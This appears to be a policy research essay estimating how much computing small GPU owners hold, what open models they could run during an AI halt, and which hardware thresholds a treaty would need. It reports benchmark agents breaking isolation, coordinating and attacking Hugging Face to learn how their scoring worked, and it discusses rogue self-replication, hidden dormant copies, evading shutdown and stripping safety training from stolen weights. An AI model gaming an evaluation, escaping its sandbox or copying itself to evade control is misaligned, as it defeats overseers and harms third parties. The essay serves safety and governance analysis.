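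A model like this can be useful without being close to the frontier. One developer who commented on *How far behind are open models?* has access to Claude Opus 4.6 but sometimes chooses the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 because it has to be supervised closely, which helps the developer keep understanding the code. That need for supervision would be a serious drawback for an attacker who wants an agent to work alone for hours.

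### Larger models and smaller equivalents

The best open models are becoming too large for small machines. Llama 3.1 405B, the largest notable open model of July 2024, would have needed about ten RTX 4090s at four bits per parameter. Two years later, K3 needs 49 RTX 5090s just to hold its weights. According to an analysis cited by theCUBE Research, the largest new open model from China each month between January and July 2026 had from about 754 billion to 2.78 trillion parameters. In five of those months, the largest new American open model had fewer than 130 billion, but Amazon's more recent Ergo has more than a trillion.

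Much smaller models soon reach any given level of capability. In January 2025, DeepSeek released a 32-billion-parameter model that scored 62% on GPQA Diamond and 74% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge. Four months later, it released an 8-billion-parameter model that scored 61% and 74% on the same tests. On Epoch AI's index, Kimi K2 Thinking, which has a trillion parameters, scored 145.6 in November 2025. Less than four months later, Qwen 3.5 Flash came within a point of that score with 35 billion parameters.

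Some of this shrinkage may exist only on benchmarks. Tencent's Hunyuan-4B scored 61% on GPQA Diamond, against 60% for an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but on MMLU-Pro it scored 52% against Claude's 77%. A very small model can evidently learn to do well on one kind of question without becoming as capable overall as a larger one.

### A month, a year or five years

A halt would stop the first of these trends but perhaps not the second. With no new frontier models, the best downloadable model would stay about K3's size, and every improvement in compression or serving software would make it easier to run. Small models could keep improving if their developers could still train them.

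A one-month halt would barely change which models people could run on their own hardware. Server owners would have K3.1 Pro, and gaming-card owners would have today's small models. With the closed models unavailable, K3.1 Pro would become the most capable model that most people could use. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time, in which defenders use the best closed models to fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities. Defenders would lose those closed models during a halt, but attackers could still use the open ones.

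Over a year, people could improve K3.1 Pro without making it larger by using better tools and agent software and training it further, as DeepSeek did with V4 Pro. A similar effort might close much of the three-month gap to Fable 5.2, but Moonshot AI, the company best placed to do this work, might also have to stop.

For gaming cards, the answer depends on how fast small models keep improving. Since the frontier would stand still, small models' lag before the halt would be the time they need to match it. The last column assumes that the lag is twice as long in real work, which is roughly the ratio between the lags on private and public benchmarks.

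| Pace of small-model progress | Time to match the halted frontier on benchmarks | Time to match it in real work |
|---|---|---|
| As before | 6–12 months | 1–2 years |
| Half as fast | 1–2 years | 2–4 years |
| A quarter as fast | 2–4 years | 4–8 years |

Progress in small models would probably slow a good deal. Alibaba and Google, which make many of the best ones, would be among the first companies to stop. Small models are also trained partly on the output of larger ones. During a halt, the best larger model available for this would be K3.1 Pro, so small models might level off near its ability and never reach that of Fable 5.2.

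It would be hard to stop progress completely. The K2 Team has published its models' training data, code, and checkpoints from every stage. Its 36-billion-parameter mixture of experts has about 4.7 billion active parameters and was first trained on 22 trillion tokens. At the usual six operations per active parameter per token, that took about 6 × 10²³ operations. A thousand H100s could do this in 18 days at a good training speed, though a month may be more realistic because such models often train less efficiently. Small owners together have thousands of times as many chips, and fine-tuning an existing model takes far fewer.

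After a five-year halt, a model running on a gaming card could plausibly match the best pre-halt models on benchmarks, even if progress slowed to a quarter of its former pace. It is much less certain that it could do the same work. The difference between home machines and servers would still be clear after one year, but might be small after five.

### If a closed model leaked

The small owners could run Claude, GPT or Gemini only if someone had leaked or stolen the weights. By Raschka's index, a stolen Fable 5.2 would put them about three months ahead of K3.1 Pro. An unreleased model could put them considerably further ahead.

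A stolen copy would also lack some of the original's restrictions. Fallbacks and monitoring run on the developer's servers, so they would not come with the weights. Training a model to refuse harmful requests does change the weights, but AISI notes that people with access to the weights can often undo that training easily. For work that the filters block, such as parts of hacking or biology, the stolen copy might therefore be more useful than the public service.

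The thief would still have to get the stolen model running. Programs like vLLM can run K3 because Moonshot AI published its design, but no public program supports the closed models. The weight files would probably reveal the size and arrangement of the layers, but not every calculation between them, and a small mistake in those calculations can make the output nonsense. If the developer served the model on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium, someone would have to rewrite the low-level code for Nvidia's GPUs. An insider who copied the serving software along with the weights would avoid most of this work. Others might need weeks or months, perhaps with K3.1 Pro's help.

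A long halt would give thieves more time to steal the weights, which would still exist on the developers' disks. For example, if each company had a 5% risk of theft per year, the chance of at least one theft over five years would be 23% for one company and 54% for three companies with independent risks. A thief might keep the model private, so that only one group would benefit. If someone posted it online and it was about K3's size, the small owners could run roughly as many copies of it as of K3 once the serving software worked.

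## How much computing would a dangerous model need?

The amount of computing depends on the harm. With a capable enough model, breaking into a company's network might take one rented eight-B300 server a few hours. A campaign by 700 agents would need about 45 such servers, and a workforce equal to a million people would need about 15,000. Even in the low case, the small owners have enough hardware for the break-in and the campaign. In the middle case, the workforce would use about half of their hardware.

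Most of the evidence comes from closed models that are more capable than any model people can download. It suggests how much computing one of these closed models would need if its weights leaked. K3 may not be able to do the same work on the same hardware.

### A break-in or a research result

Some expert-level tasks now cost a few dollars. In one of AISI's hacking puzzles, GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes and 22 seconds and cost $1.73, according to ProPakistani's *GPT 5.5 Reportedly Ahead of Anthropic’s Hyped Up Mythos in Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* gives the cost of finding one critical flaw in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. An earlier model ran for 25 hours, at a cost of $350, without finding it. A newer one found it for $43 in July, and by September finding it took 13 minutes and cost $4.24. Xint sells automated security testing and chose the flaw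 itself, so this is probably a flattering example.

A whole break-in costs more. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes its hardest simulated company network, which has no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 runs. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run, and about $50 for the fastest. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, needed 42.6 hours and $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

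The conditions favored the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists three advantages: AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The first matters least here, because safeguards would offer little protection once the weights were stolen. A security team might have made a large difference.

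Anthropic spent far more on a research problem. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview found a better attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme that had survived two years of expert review. The attack halves the scheme's effective key size. A group of agents took about 60 hours and $100,000 to find, develop and verify it. The supervising researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography.

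A second result, an attack on a weakened version of the AES cipher, also cost about $100,000 and took roughly a week and one billion output tokens. Neither result threatens systems in use. The HAWK attack can be checked by running it, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that the AES attack was correct. An attacker without experts would therefore gain most from problems where a computer can test the answer.

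### Hundreds of agents

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a hacking benchmark. They were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those went on to attack Hugging Face, apparently mainly to learn how the benchmark's scoring worked. The counts come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written by two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

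If one server with eight B300s can run about 16 agents, 700 agents need about 45 servers and 1,200 need 75. Renting 45 servers would cost $22,000–26,000 a day. Those 45 servers equal 900 H100-equivalents, or 0.15% of the middle-case estimate of small owners' hardware that could run K3. Even in the low case, small owners would have enough hardware for dozens of 700-agent groups.

The attack may not have needed 700 agents. One agent found working login credentials and, a day later, the first serious weakness. Another was the first to run its own code on Hugging Face's servers. Hundreds more joined after these breakthroughs, and the agent that coordinated much of the group's earlier work had already remarked on "too many duplicate efforts." However, Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that even a very long-lived agent probably could not have reached alone. For example, some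 agents ran experiments likely to ruin their own task so that the others could use the results.

### The same work on one server or a swarm

Comparing these cases with small owners' hardware requires converting their costs into output tokens. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that a 100-million-token test on one of AISI's earlier networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. At that price, $168 buys about 200 million tokens. Nearly all of them would be input, because an agent rereads its history at every step. If output made up about 0.3% of the total, as in the coding sessions that Quilici and colleagues replayed, the model wrote roughly 600,000 tokens. An agent averaging 32 output tokens per second for 15.4 hours would write 1.8 million, so the true number may lie between the two.

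At 50 tokens per second, GPT-5.5 would have written about 31,000 tokens in its 10 minutes. HAWK cost about as much as AES, so it may also have taken a billion tokens. For the Hugging Face incident, Wijk and colleagues say the transcripts were often many millions of tokens long, but part of each was output from tools. A reasonable guess is that each agent wrote three million tokens itself.

The table shows how long K3 would take to write that much. The "old server" runs K3 from ordinary memory at two tokens per second, and the swarm is 56 home GPUs.

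| Case | Estimated output | One eight-B300 server | One old server | One home swarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5's puzzle | 31,000 tokens | 3 minutes | 4 hours | 17 hours |
| Zero Energy, median run | 0.6–1.8 million tokens | 1–2.5 hours | 4–10 days | 2–6 weeks |
| HAWK or AES | 1 billion tokens | 2–3 weeks | 16 years | 4–8 months |
| Hugging Face, 1,200 agents | 3.6 billion tokens | 7–11 weeks | 57 years | 1–2 years |

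The puzzle and the break-in are each a single chain of work, so the server runs at its top speed for one user, which is 200 tokens per second, and the swarm runs at half a token per second. In the other two tasks, many agents share the hardware, and together they produce 550–900 tokens per second on the server and 50–100 on the swarm. None of the times include reading long prompts or waiting for tools.

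Converting dollars into server time gives larger numbers than the token estimate. At $20–24 an hour, $168 rents the B300 server for seven or eight hours, and $100,000 rents it for about six months. Prices for closed models include the developer's profit, and the models may be larger than K3. A thief running a stolen model would need any extra computing that a larger model requires but would not pay the developer's profit, so one server might need between two weeks and six months to produce a result like HAWK. Finishing in 60 hours would take 5–8 servers based on the token estimate, or about 70–80 based on the price.

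#### When slow output is good enough

An attacker can work slowly when nobody is reacting. HAWK had been public for years, and an attack on it that took eight months to find would have been just as damaging. Searching software for flaws, planning, and reading stolen documents can also be done slowly, although someone else may fix a flaw in the meantime.

Speed matters more when breaking into a network that someone is defending. The agents in the Hugging Face attack took about 11 hours to get from first reading data on the company's servers to running their own code there. Two days later, the company locked out those that remained. Agents in a home swarm would write 60–90 times more slowly. If writing took up most of those 11 hours, the same step would take them four to six weeks, long after the company had locked them out. Live phone fraud would be impossible at that speed, because a single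 sentence would take most of a minute.

### A large workforce

An agent running around the clock works 168 hours a week. If it got as much done per hour as a person with a 40-hour job, it would replace about four people, and 240,000 agents would do the work of a million. They would need about 15,000 servers with eight B300 GPUs each, which would cost roughly $3 billion a year to rent at current prices. Today's models can't match people at every kind of work, so the real requirement could be several times higher, or there may be jobs that no number of agents could do.

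AI research would need much more hardware than this, because researchers also have to run experiments. OpenAI used about half its computing for research in 2025, or roughly 870,000 H100-equivalents at the end of the year. That is more than all the small owners' hardware that could run K3 in the middle case, and some of that hardware would be needed to run the agents themselves. Large training runs would also need thousands of chips in one place. Agents on scattered hardware could still look for better algorithms or train small models, but they couldn't replicate a leading developer's work.

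Mathematics and cryptography need few experiments, so they would be affected much less. At 10 million tokens per second, the middle case would produce a billion tokens, the size of the HAWK effort, every 100 seconds, and there would soon be too few people to check the results.

### Could a model keep itself running?

METR's 2024 rogue replication threat model describes how a workforce of AI agents could arise without anyone planning it. A model's weights escape their developer's control, or the developer publishes them. Agents running on those weights then earn or steal money, use it to get computing power, and install more copies. They spread the copies out and hide them so that nobody can shut them all down at once.

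By the same arithmetic, a population equal to a thousand people would need about 15 eight-B300 servers, and one equal to a million would need 15,000. METR's range is thousands to millions of people. Hardly anyone would notice a rental at the low end of that range, but a population equal to one million people would need about half of all the hardware in the middle case.

Money would be one limit on the size of a population of AI agents. METR gives the example of business email fraud, where a 5% share of the market would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. With $200 million, the population could rent about 1,000 servers and run about 16,000 agents, equivalent to about 70,000 people. Each agent would have to earn only $1.40 an hour to pay for its share of a server. If a halt raised rents tenfold, each would have to earn $14 an hour, but AI labor would also be scarcer and worth more.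 Finding customers and passing identity checks might be harder than covering the rent.

#### What researchers have measured since

Theft is the other way to get computing, and here some measurements exist. A population that spreads by breaking into servers grows if:

attempts per copy before shutdown × chance that an attempt succeeds > 1

Air and colleagues ran some tests in which each new copy also had to launch the next attack by itself. The 122-billion-parameter Qwen managed this in 2 of 32 runs, so each copy would need more than 16 attempts to replace itself. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of its attempts to install Qwen, and at that rate two attempts would be enough. The test targets were easy to break into and already had suitable GPUs. Real targets would be harder, and few servers on the internet could hold even this Qwen model.

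A model of K3's size could run on far fewer hosts, only about 30,000 servers in the middle case. Each costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, and its owner would probably notice if it stopped running its usual workload. Small models can run on many more machines. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen copied itself in a third of its runs on a single older GPU. It is much less capable than K3, so its copies would be less dangerous even though they could spread more easily.

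Developers now give self-replication less weight in their safety rules. Air and colleagues note that Anthropic removed it in 2026 from the thresholds that trigger stronger safeguards. OpenAI moved it to a different category, so it no longer delays a release.

Others have explored the idea in fiction. *What if Agent-4 breaks out?* compares several scenarios in which AIs copy themselves across cloud computers, as preparation for its author's own timeline. A commenter on *AI 2027 Rogue Replication Timeline* had expected larger effects, but concluded that a roughly human-level model would be too big for the rogue population to exceed a few million. That limit assumes every data center is running. The small owners' hardware would support about 330,000 agents in the middle case, and only if the rogue population had all of it.

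### Do a few copies suffice?

One argument for worrying about any surviving hardware is that some harms need only one success. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon might need only one very good answer. An old server could generate 50,000 tokens in seven hours. The remaining obstacles would be materials and laboratory skill, which more GPUs don't provide. On a related point, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that once an AI can copy itself reliably, shutting down servers no longer works as a safety measure, because the copies best at evading detection survive and multiply.

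The computing side of this argument is strong. In the Zero Energy, HAWK and V8 cases, a model did work that once took skilled people, on a budget that thousands of groups could afford. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), from a cryptography blog, notes that the HAWK attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics. The attack extended tools that experts already knew, which suggests that similar sums could produce more results of this kind.

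The link to grave harm is weaker. The targets were a simulated network, a signature scheme that nobody had deployed and a browser flaw that researchers were looking for. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a security company's test on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the "Easy" challenges and 39% of the "Hard" ones, but none in the top category, "Elite." More attempts might change that, or the model might not be good enough. AISI's tests so far have also not included a defender who fights back.

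The opposing argument is that defenders recover from single attacks, so a lasting danger has to keep growing, which takes a lot of computing. If so, shutting down the big data centers would remove most of the risk, even if thousands of copies survived elsewhere.

The Hugging Face attack offers some support. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls it "a major warning shot." But all of the attacking agents ran on computing that OpenAI controlled. When a large share of them, including the main coordinators, stopped at once early on July 12, the attack lost most of its momentum, more than a day before Hugging Face locked out the rest. It also lost momentum because the agents had failed to find what they were looking for. Switching off the computing works when the agents have no copies elsewhere.

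It is less clear that lasting danger requires large numbers of AI workers. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario* doubts that the world could make good use of hundreds of millions of them arriving within a year, and argues that a takeover wouldn't depend on having so many. AI workers running on 15 servers could steal money for years if they stayed hidden. Recovering from an attack also takes computing. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of GPT-5.6 Sol to make sense of the Hugging Face attack in six days. During a halt, investigators would have to do that work with open models and compete with everyone else for the same scarce servers.

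Removing the large data centers would therefore severely limit the size of an AI workforce, and would limit AI research much more. It would do little to stop a small group that already has a dangerous model. Whether such a group exists depends mostly on which weights are available, because a better model can do the same work with much less computing. GPT-5.6 Sol failed at Zero Energy however often it tried, and its successor succeeded for $168 five months later. A halt would limit small-scale harm mainly by stopping the training of the next successor. Attacks with existing models would still get cheaper as people improved their tools, but probably not from $350 to $4 in a few months.

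## Which hardware would a halt have to cover?

To keep every model of a trillion parameters or more out of GPU memory, a halt would have to cover even single servers with about 600 GB of GPU memory. At Kimi K3's 4.5 bits per parameter, a trillion parameters take up about 560 GB, and the model needs some more memory to run.

The most detailed halt proposal sets its limit at roughly twice that size. This limit would prevent unregistered GPU clusters from running K3, but the owner of a single server with eight H200s could still run a model about six months behind the frontier.

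### Existing rules and the 16-H100 limit

Current laws mostly regulate the training of models. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the EU AI Act, a since-revoked U.S. executive order, and the UK's emerging code of practice. All three set thresholds for the computing used to train a model, and none imposes duties on running one. The "Compute Pause Button" proposed by Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) would restrict access to computing, but it is also meant to prevent training.

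The revoked U.S. order did include a hardware rule. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, gives its threshold as 10²⁰ operations per second for clusters with links faster than 300 gigabits per second. That is about 100,000 H100s, counting 16-bit operations, so the rule would have applied to almost none of the small owners.

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that favors a halt, set a far lower limit in their draft treaty. It covers any cluster with "aggregate effective computing capacity or accelerator memory greater than 16 H100-equivalents," which is 15,824 trillion 16-bit operations per second or 1,280 GB of memory. Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers add up to more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they work on a job together.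 One of the treaty's examples is three eight-H100 servers in the same building.

Countries would have 120 days to bring all covered clusters into declared facilities, where inspectors could monitor their use. Owners of small clusters might have to move them into a larger data center and use them remotely. Authorities enforcing a halt on frontier models could use the same register, but they would also have to check which models were running, because the treaty allows existing models.

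Scher and colleagues chose 16 mainly because of how long training would take:

training time = operations needed ÷ (peak operations per second × share of the peak achieved)

At half their peak 8-bit speed, 16 H100s take 7.3 days to perform 10²² operations, the level at which the treaty requires monitoring, and two years to perform 10²⁴, the level at which it bans training. Cost was another reason for the 16-H100 threshold, since that many cost about $500,000 in 2025 and very few individuals own them. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says an H100 has 3–10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware and that the thresholds are meant to exclude most household and personal use.

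A lower limit would also be harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues expect that authorities could easily find data centers with 100,000 chips and probably those with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and think the search may become quite difficult below 100. They still consider a limit of 16 workable, but say the treaty's technical body might have to lower it to 8.

The memory limit is newer than the rest of the definition. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) gives both the original wording, which counted only computing power, and the revised one. MIRI added the 1,280 GB limit to make it harder to train a large model on many small clusters, but the limit matters at least as much for running models.

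### Testing the limit on real machines

The table counts H100-equivalents in 8-bit operations, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* does. Counting in 16-bit operations, as the treaty does, gives nearly the same ratios for these chips.

| Installation | H100-equivalents | GPU memory | What it can run | Over 16 by computing? | Over 1,280 GB? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight H100s | 8 | 640 GB | about 900 billion parameters | no | no |
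| Eight H200s | 8 | 1,128 GB | DeepSeek V4 Pro (1.6 trillion) | no | no |
| Four B200s | 10 | 768 GB | Mistral Large 4 (1 trillion) | no | no |
| Sixteen H100s | 16 | 1,280 GB | DeepSeek V4 Pro | no | no |
| Sixteen H200s | 16 | 2,256 GB | Kimi K3 | no | yes |
| Eight B200s | 20 | 1,536 GB | K3 at three bits | yes | yes |
| Eight B300s | 20 | 2,304 GB | Kimi K3 | yes | yes |
| 93 home PCs with RTX 5090s, as a swarm | 40 | 2,976 GB | K3, very slowly | yes, together | yes, together |
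| Old server with 2 TB of ordinary memory and two RTX 3090s | 0.3 | 48 GB | K3, at about two tokens per second | no | no |

The B300 server counts as 18 instead of 20 if one uses the lower speeds on some specification sheets, but it is over the limit either way.

A cluster of 16 H200s is the clearest case for a memory limit. The treaty's original wording covered only clusters with more than 16 H100-equivalents, so it would have left out this one, which counts as exactly 16. With good software, the cluster could run K3 for dozens of users.

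Under the 1,280 GB memory limit, no unregistered cluster can hold K3 as published, because the weights alone take up 1,561 GB. The limit excludes K3 by coincidence, since MIRI based the limit on the memory of 16 H100s and not on the size of any model.

Somewhat smaller models still fit. At 4.5 bits per parameter, with a fifth of the memory left free, 1,280 GB holds a model of about 1.8 trillion parameters. Amazon's Ergo, which is about six months behind the frontier, would take up about 620 GB and fit easily on one server with eight H200s.

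The swarm is formally a covered cluster because its machines work on a job together. But each PC alone counts as less than half an H100, so no register of large clusters would list its owner.

### Operations per second or memory?

A limit on operations per second fits training because a training run needs a huge total number of operations, so halving the speed doubles the time. For a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, 16 H100s would need about 1,000 years. Considering training time alone, the limit could be several times higher and still prevent frontier training.

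Running a model requires no such total. K3 needs about 208 billion operations per token, so 16 H100s could in principle do the arithmetic for 150,000 tokens per second. A limit on arithmetic alone would keep K3 below 10 tokens per second only if it were set at about a thousandth of an H100's speed, which is less than the AI chip in a recent phone can do. Most owners can't run K3 because they don't have enough memory to hold it.

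Scher and colleagues write that memory matters less than operations per second for training, but more for inference. A memory limit also has to be much lower to constrain inference than to constrain training. Rahman calculates that the 1,280 GB limit cuts the largest model that one unregistered cluster could train from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. The same cluster could run a model 20 times that size. Training needs about 14 bytes of memory per parameter in this calculation, because the chips also have to store the corrections to each parameter and a record of earlier corrections. A finished model stored at 4.5 bits per parameter needs little more than half a byte for each one.

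#### Which memory counts

The treaty's limit is on "accelerator memory", but MIRI describes it as 1,280 GB of high-bandwidth memory, the fast kind in data-center GPUs. Gaming and workstation cards use GDDR memory instead. Seventeen RTX PRO 6000 workstation cards have enough memory for K3's weights and count as only eight or nine H100s. They have no high-bandwidth memory, so a limit that counted only high-bandwidth memory would miss them.

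Counting every graphics card's memory, however, would cover gaming PCs that are useless for a frontier-scale model. A design studio or school with a little over 160 of them, each with an 8 GB card, would exceed 1,280 GB in one building. Counting only cards with at least 24 GB would exclude these PCs and still include the workstation cards.

Neither version covers the old server in the last row, because it keeps K3's experts in ordinary memory. A limit on ordinary memory would have to start at about 1.5 TB, and many companies run databases on servers with that much. Since K3 runs slowly on these servers, a government might reasonably decide not to cover them, although even a slow copy could help someone cause harm that requires just one good answer.

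### How far down to go

No public data show how the small owners' three million H100-equivalents divide into large and small clusters. The next table is therefore based on guesses, with the assumed typical cluster size in parentheses: 60% in clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents (30,000), 25% between 1,000 and 10,000 (3,000), 10% between 100 and 1,000 (300), 2.5% between 16 and 100 (40), and 2.5% in clusters of 16 or fewer (8). I also assume that each owner has one cluster.

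Each row includes everything in the rows above it. The last column counts only what small owners could still run, assuming the earlier middle case for the share of chips that are free and suitable.

| Threshold (H100-equivalents) | Who is added | Small owners covered | What could still run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 100,000 | xAI, perhaps some CoreWeave and Chinese sites | almost none | 20,000 copies of K3 |
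| Over 10,000 | Tesla, most of CoreWeave, bigger neoclouds, national supercomputers | 60 | 8,000 copies of K3 |
| Over 1,000 | most other neoclouds | 300 | 3,000 copies of K3 |
| Over 100 | the smallest GPU clouds, better-equipped universities | 1,300 | 1,000 copies of K3 |
| Over 16, computing only | firms and university groups with a few servers | 3,200 | perhaps 200 copies of K3; 1,200 of V4 Pro |
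| Over 16, or over 1,280 GB | pairs of H200 servers | slightly more | no K3 in GPU memory; 1,200 copies of V4 Pro |
| Over 8, or over 640 GB | single H200 servers | 6,000 | models up to about 900 billion parameters |
| Every data-center GPU | single H100 servers and smaller machines | 13,000 or more | K3 in swarms or from ordinary memory; small models |
| Every card with 24 GB or more | home PCs | 2–6 million people | K3 from ordinary memory; small models |

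The estimated numbers of owners could easily be wrong by a factor of three. The more reliable conclusions are that a few hundred owners hold most of the capacity and that the number of owners rises steeply as the threshold falls.

The estimate of 1,200 copies of V4 Pro is based on the assumption that a quarter of the free capacity in the smallest clusters is in eight-H200 servers. At about 11 agents per server, those copies could run about 13,000 agents, or 4% of the 330,000 that K3 could support if authorities stopped only the largest operators. Lowering the threshold to 16 would therefore remove most of a potential AI workforce, but it would not stop every group that wants to run a single copy.

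A limit of 8 H100-equivalents or 640 GB comes close to excluding every trillion-parameter model. Eight H100s have 640 GB, so the rule would not quite cover them. Kimi K2.6 needs about that much memory to run, and Mistral Large 4 might just fit for one user. A three-bit version of either would fit comfortably, perhaps with some loss of quality. To be safe, the rule would have to cover eight-H100 servers, which are very common among small owners.

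#### The cost to ordinary users

Rahman expects the 1,280 GB limit to be a small burden because it exempts research workstations, typical cloud servers for inference and "DGX-class servers (640 GB)", Nvidia's standard eight-GPU machines. (One sentence in the paper puts the cutoff at 4,000 GB, which contradicts the paper's recommendation.) The 640 GB figure fits the H100 generation. A server with eight B200s has 1,536 GB and 20 H100-equivalents, so a hospital or university group that upgraded to one would lose its exemption. Unless authorities raise the limit, it will apply to more ordinary users with every generation of chips.

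They may instead have to lower it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. To keep the same level of control, the limit would have to fall from 16 to 5.3 after one year and 0.6 after three. A few months after that, a single RTX 5090 would reach the limit. The treaty bans much AI research partly to prevent this.

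A register of a few thousand owners would involve paperwork, inspections and sometimes moving a server. Including home PCs would mean inspecting or restricting millions of people's computers. Scher and colleagues doubt this is possible and consider it morally undesirable. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) hope that consumer computers would be exempt, unless sufficiently advanced models have already spread or dangerous uses need very little computing. They rate the technology for monitoring consumer hardware as low in readiness, which on their scale means that no working prototypes exist.

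Rented hardware is easier to cover, because the rules can apply to the company that rents it out. Ansari reviews proposals that would make cloud companies verify their customers' identities and keep records. Such checks work better for customers with large, long-running jobs than for those who send many small requests. Someone who rents a whole B300 server for weeks resembles the first kind of customer, so rules for about 200 cloud companies could reach many thousands of renters. The rules would not reach people who own their hardware, and Ansari treats local use as a gap in coverage.

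### Shutting down computing in an emergency

Authorities planning a halt might have months to compile a register, but they might have only days if an AI system had escaped control. Barnett and colleagues consider it relatively straightforward to shut down AI systems confined to data centers, but they are unsure whether a shutdown is technically possible if a system has spread widely to personal computers. The last resorts they list for further research include switching off parts of the power grid and using electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics.

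*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the research organization RAND, concludes that an electromagnetic pulse may not be a viable way to counter a rogue AI. Covering the contiguous United States at high strength would take roughly 50 to 100 nuclear detonations in space. Ordinary buildings would shield much of the equipment inside, and other nuclear powers might think they were under attack.

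Shutting down the internet looks little better. The internet has few central points of failure, and Vermeer expects that even a successful shutdown would contain a rogue AI without destroying it. A shutdown would break up a swarm, but a copy of K3 on a single server could keep running offline, where it could do much less harm.

Vermeer leaves out local measures such as cutting power to data centers, but he says they are probably critical parts of an overall strategy. Where authorities can identify specific targets, he expects such measures to work better than a pulse and do less damage.

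In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) sorts possible responses into three classes by severity. Denying an AI system its computing infrastructure is in the middle class, and shutting down power and production is in the highest. He warns that a contained system might leave dormant copies on scattered devices, and so would have to be eliminated before anyone lifts the restrictions. In that case, someone would have to check the disks of a small owner's server as well as switch it off.

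GPU servers held by small owners, who have only one or two each, fall between the data centers and the personal computers that Barnett and colleagues describe. These servers are as easy to unplug as those in a large data center, if someone knows where they are. Axios reports that strong AI systems run across multiple computers, so there is no single plug to pull. Each copy of K3 can have a single plug, but there may be thousands of copies in different buildings.

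Another RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), warns that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. It recommends that governments improve information sharing, including tracking of computing resources. Most of that information is already available for the largest operators, but authorities would have to collect it for several thousand owners of single servers before an emergency began.
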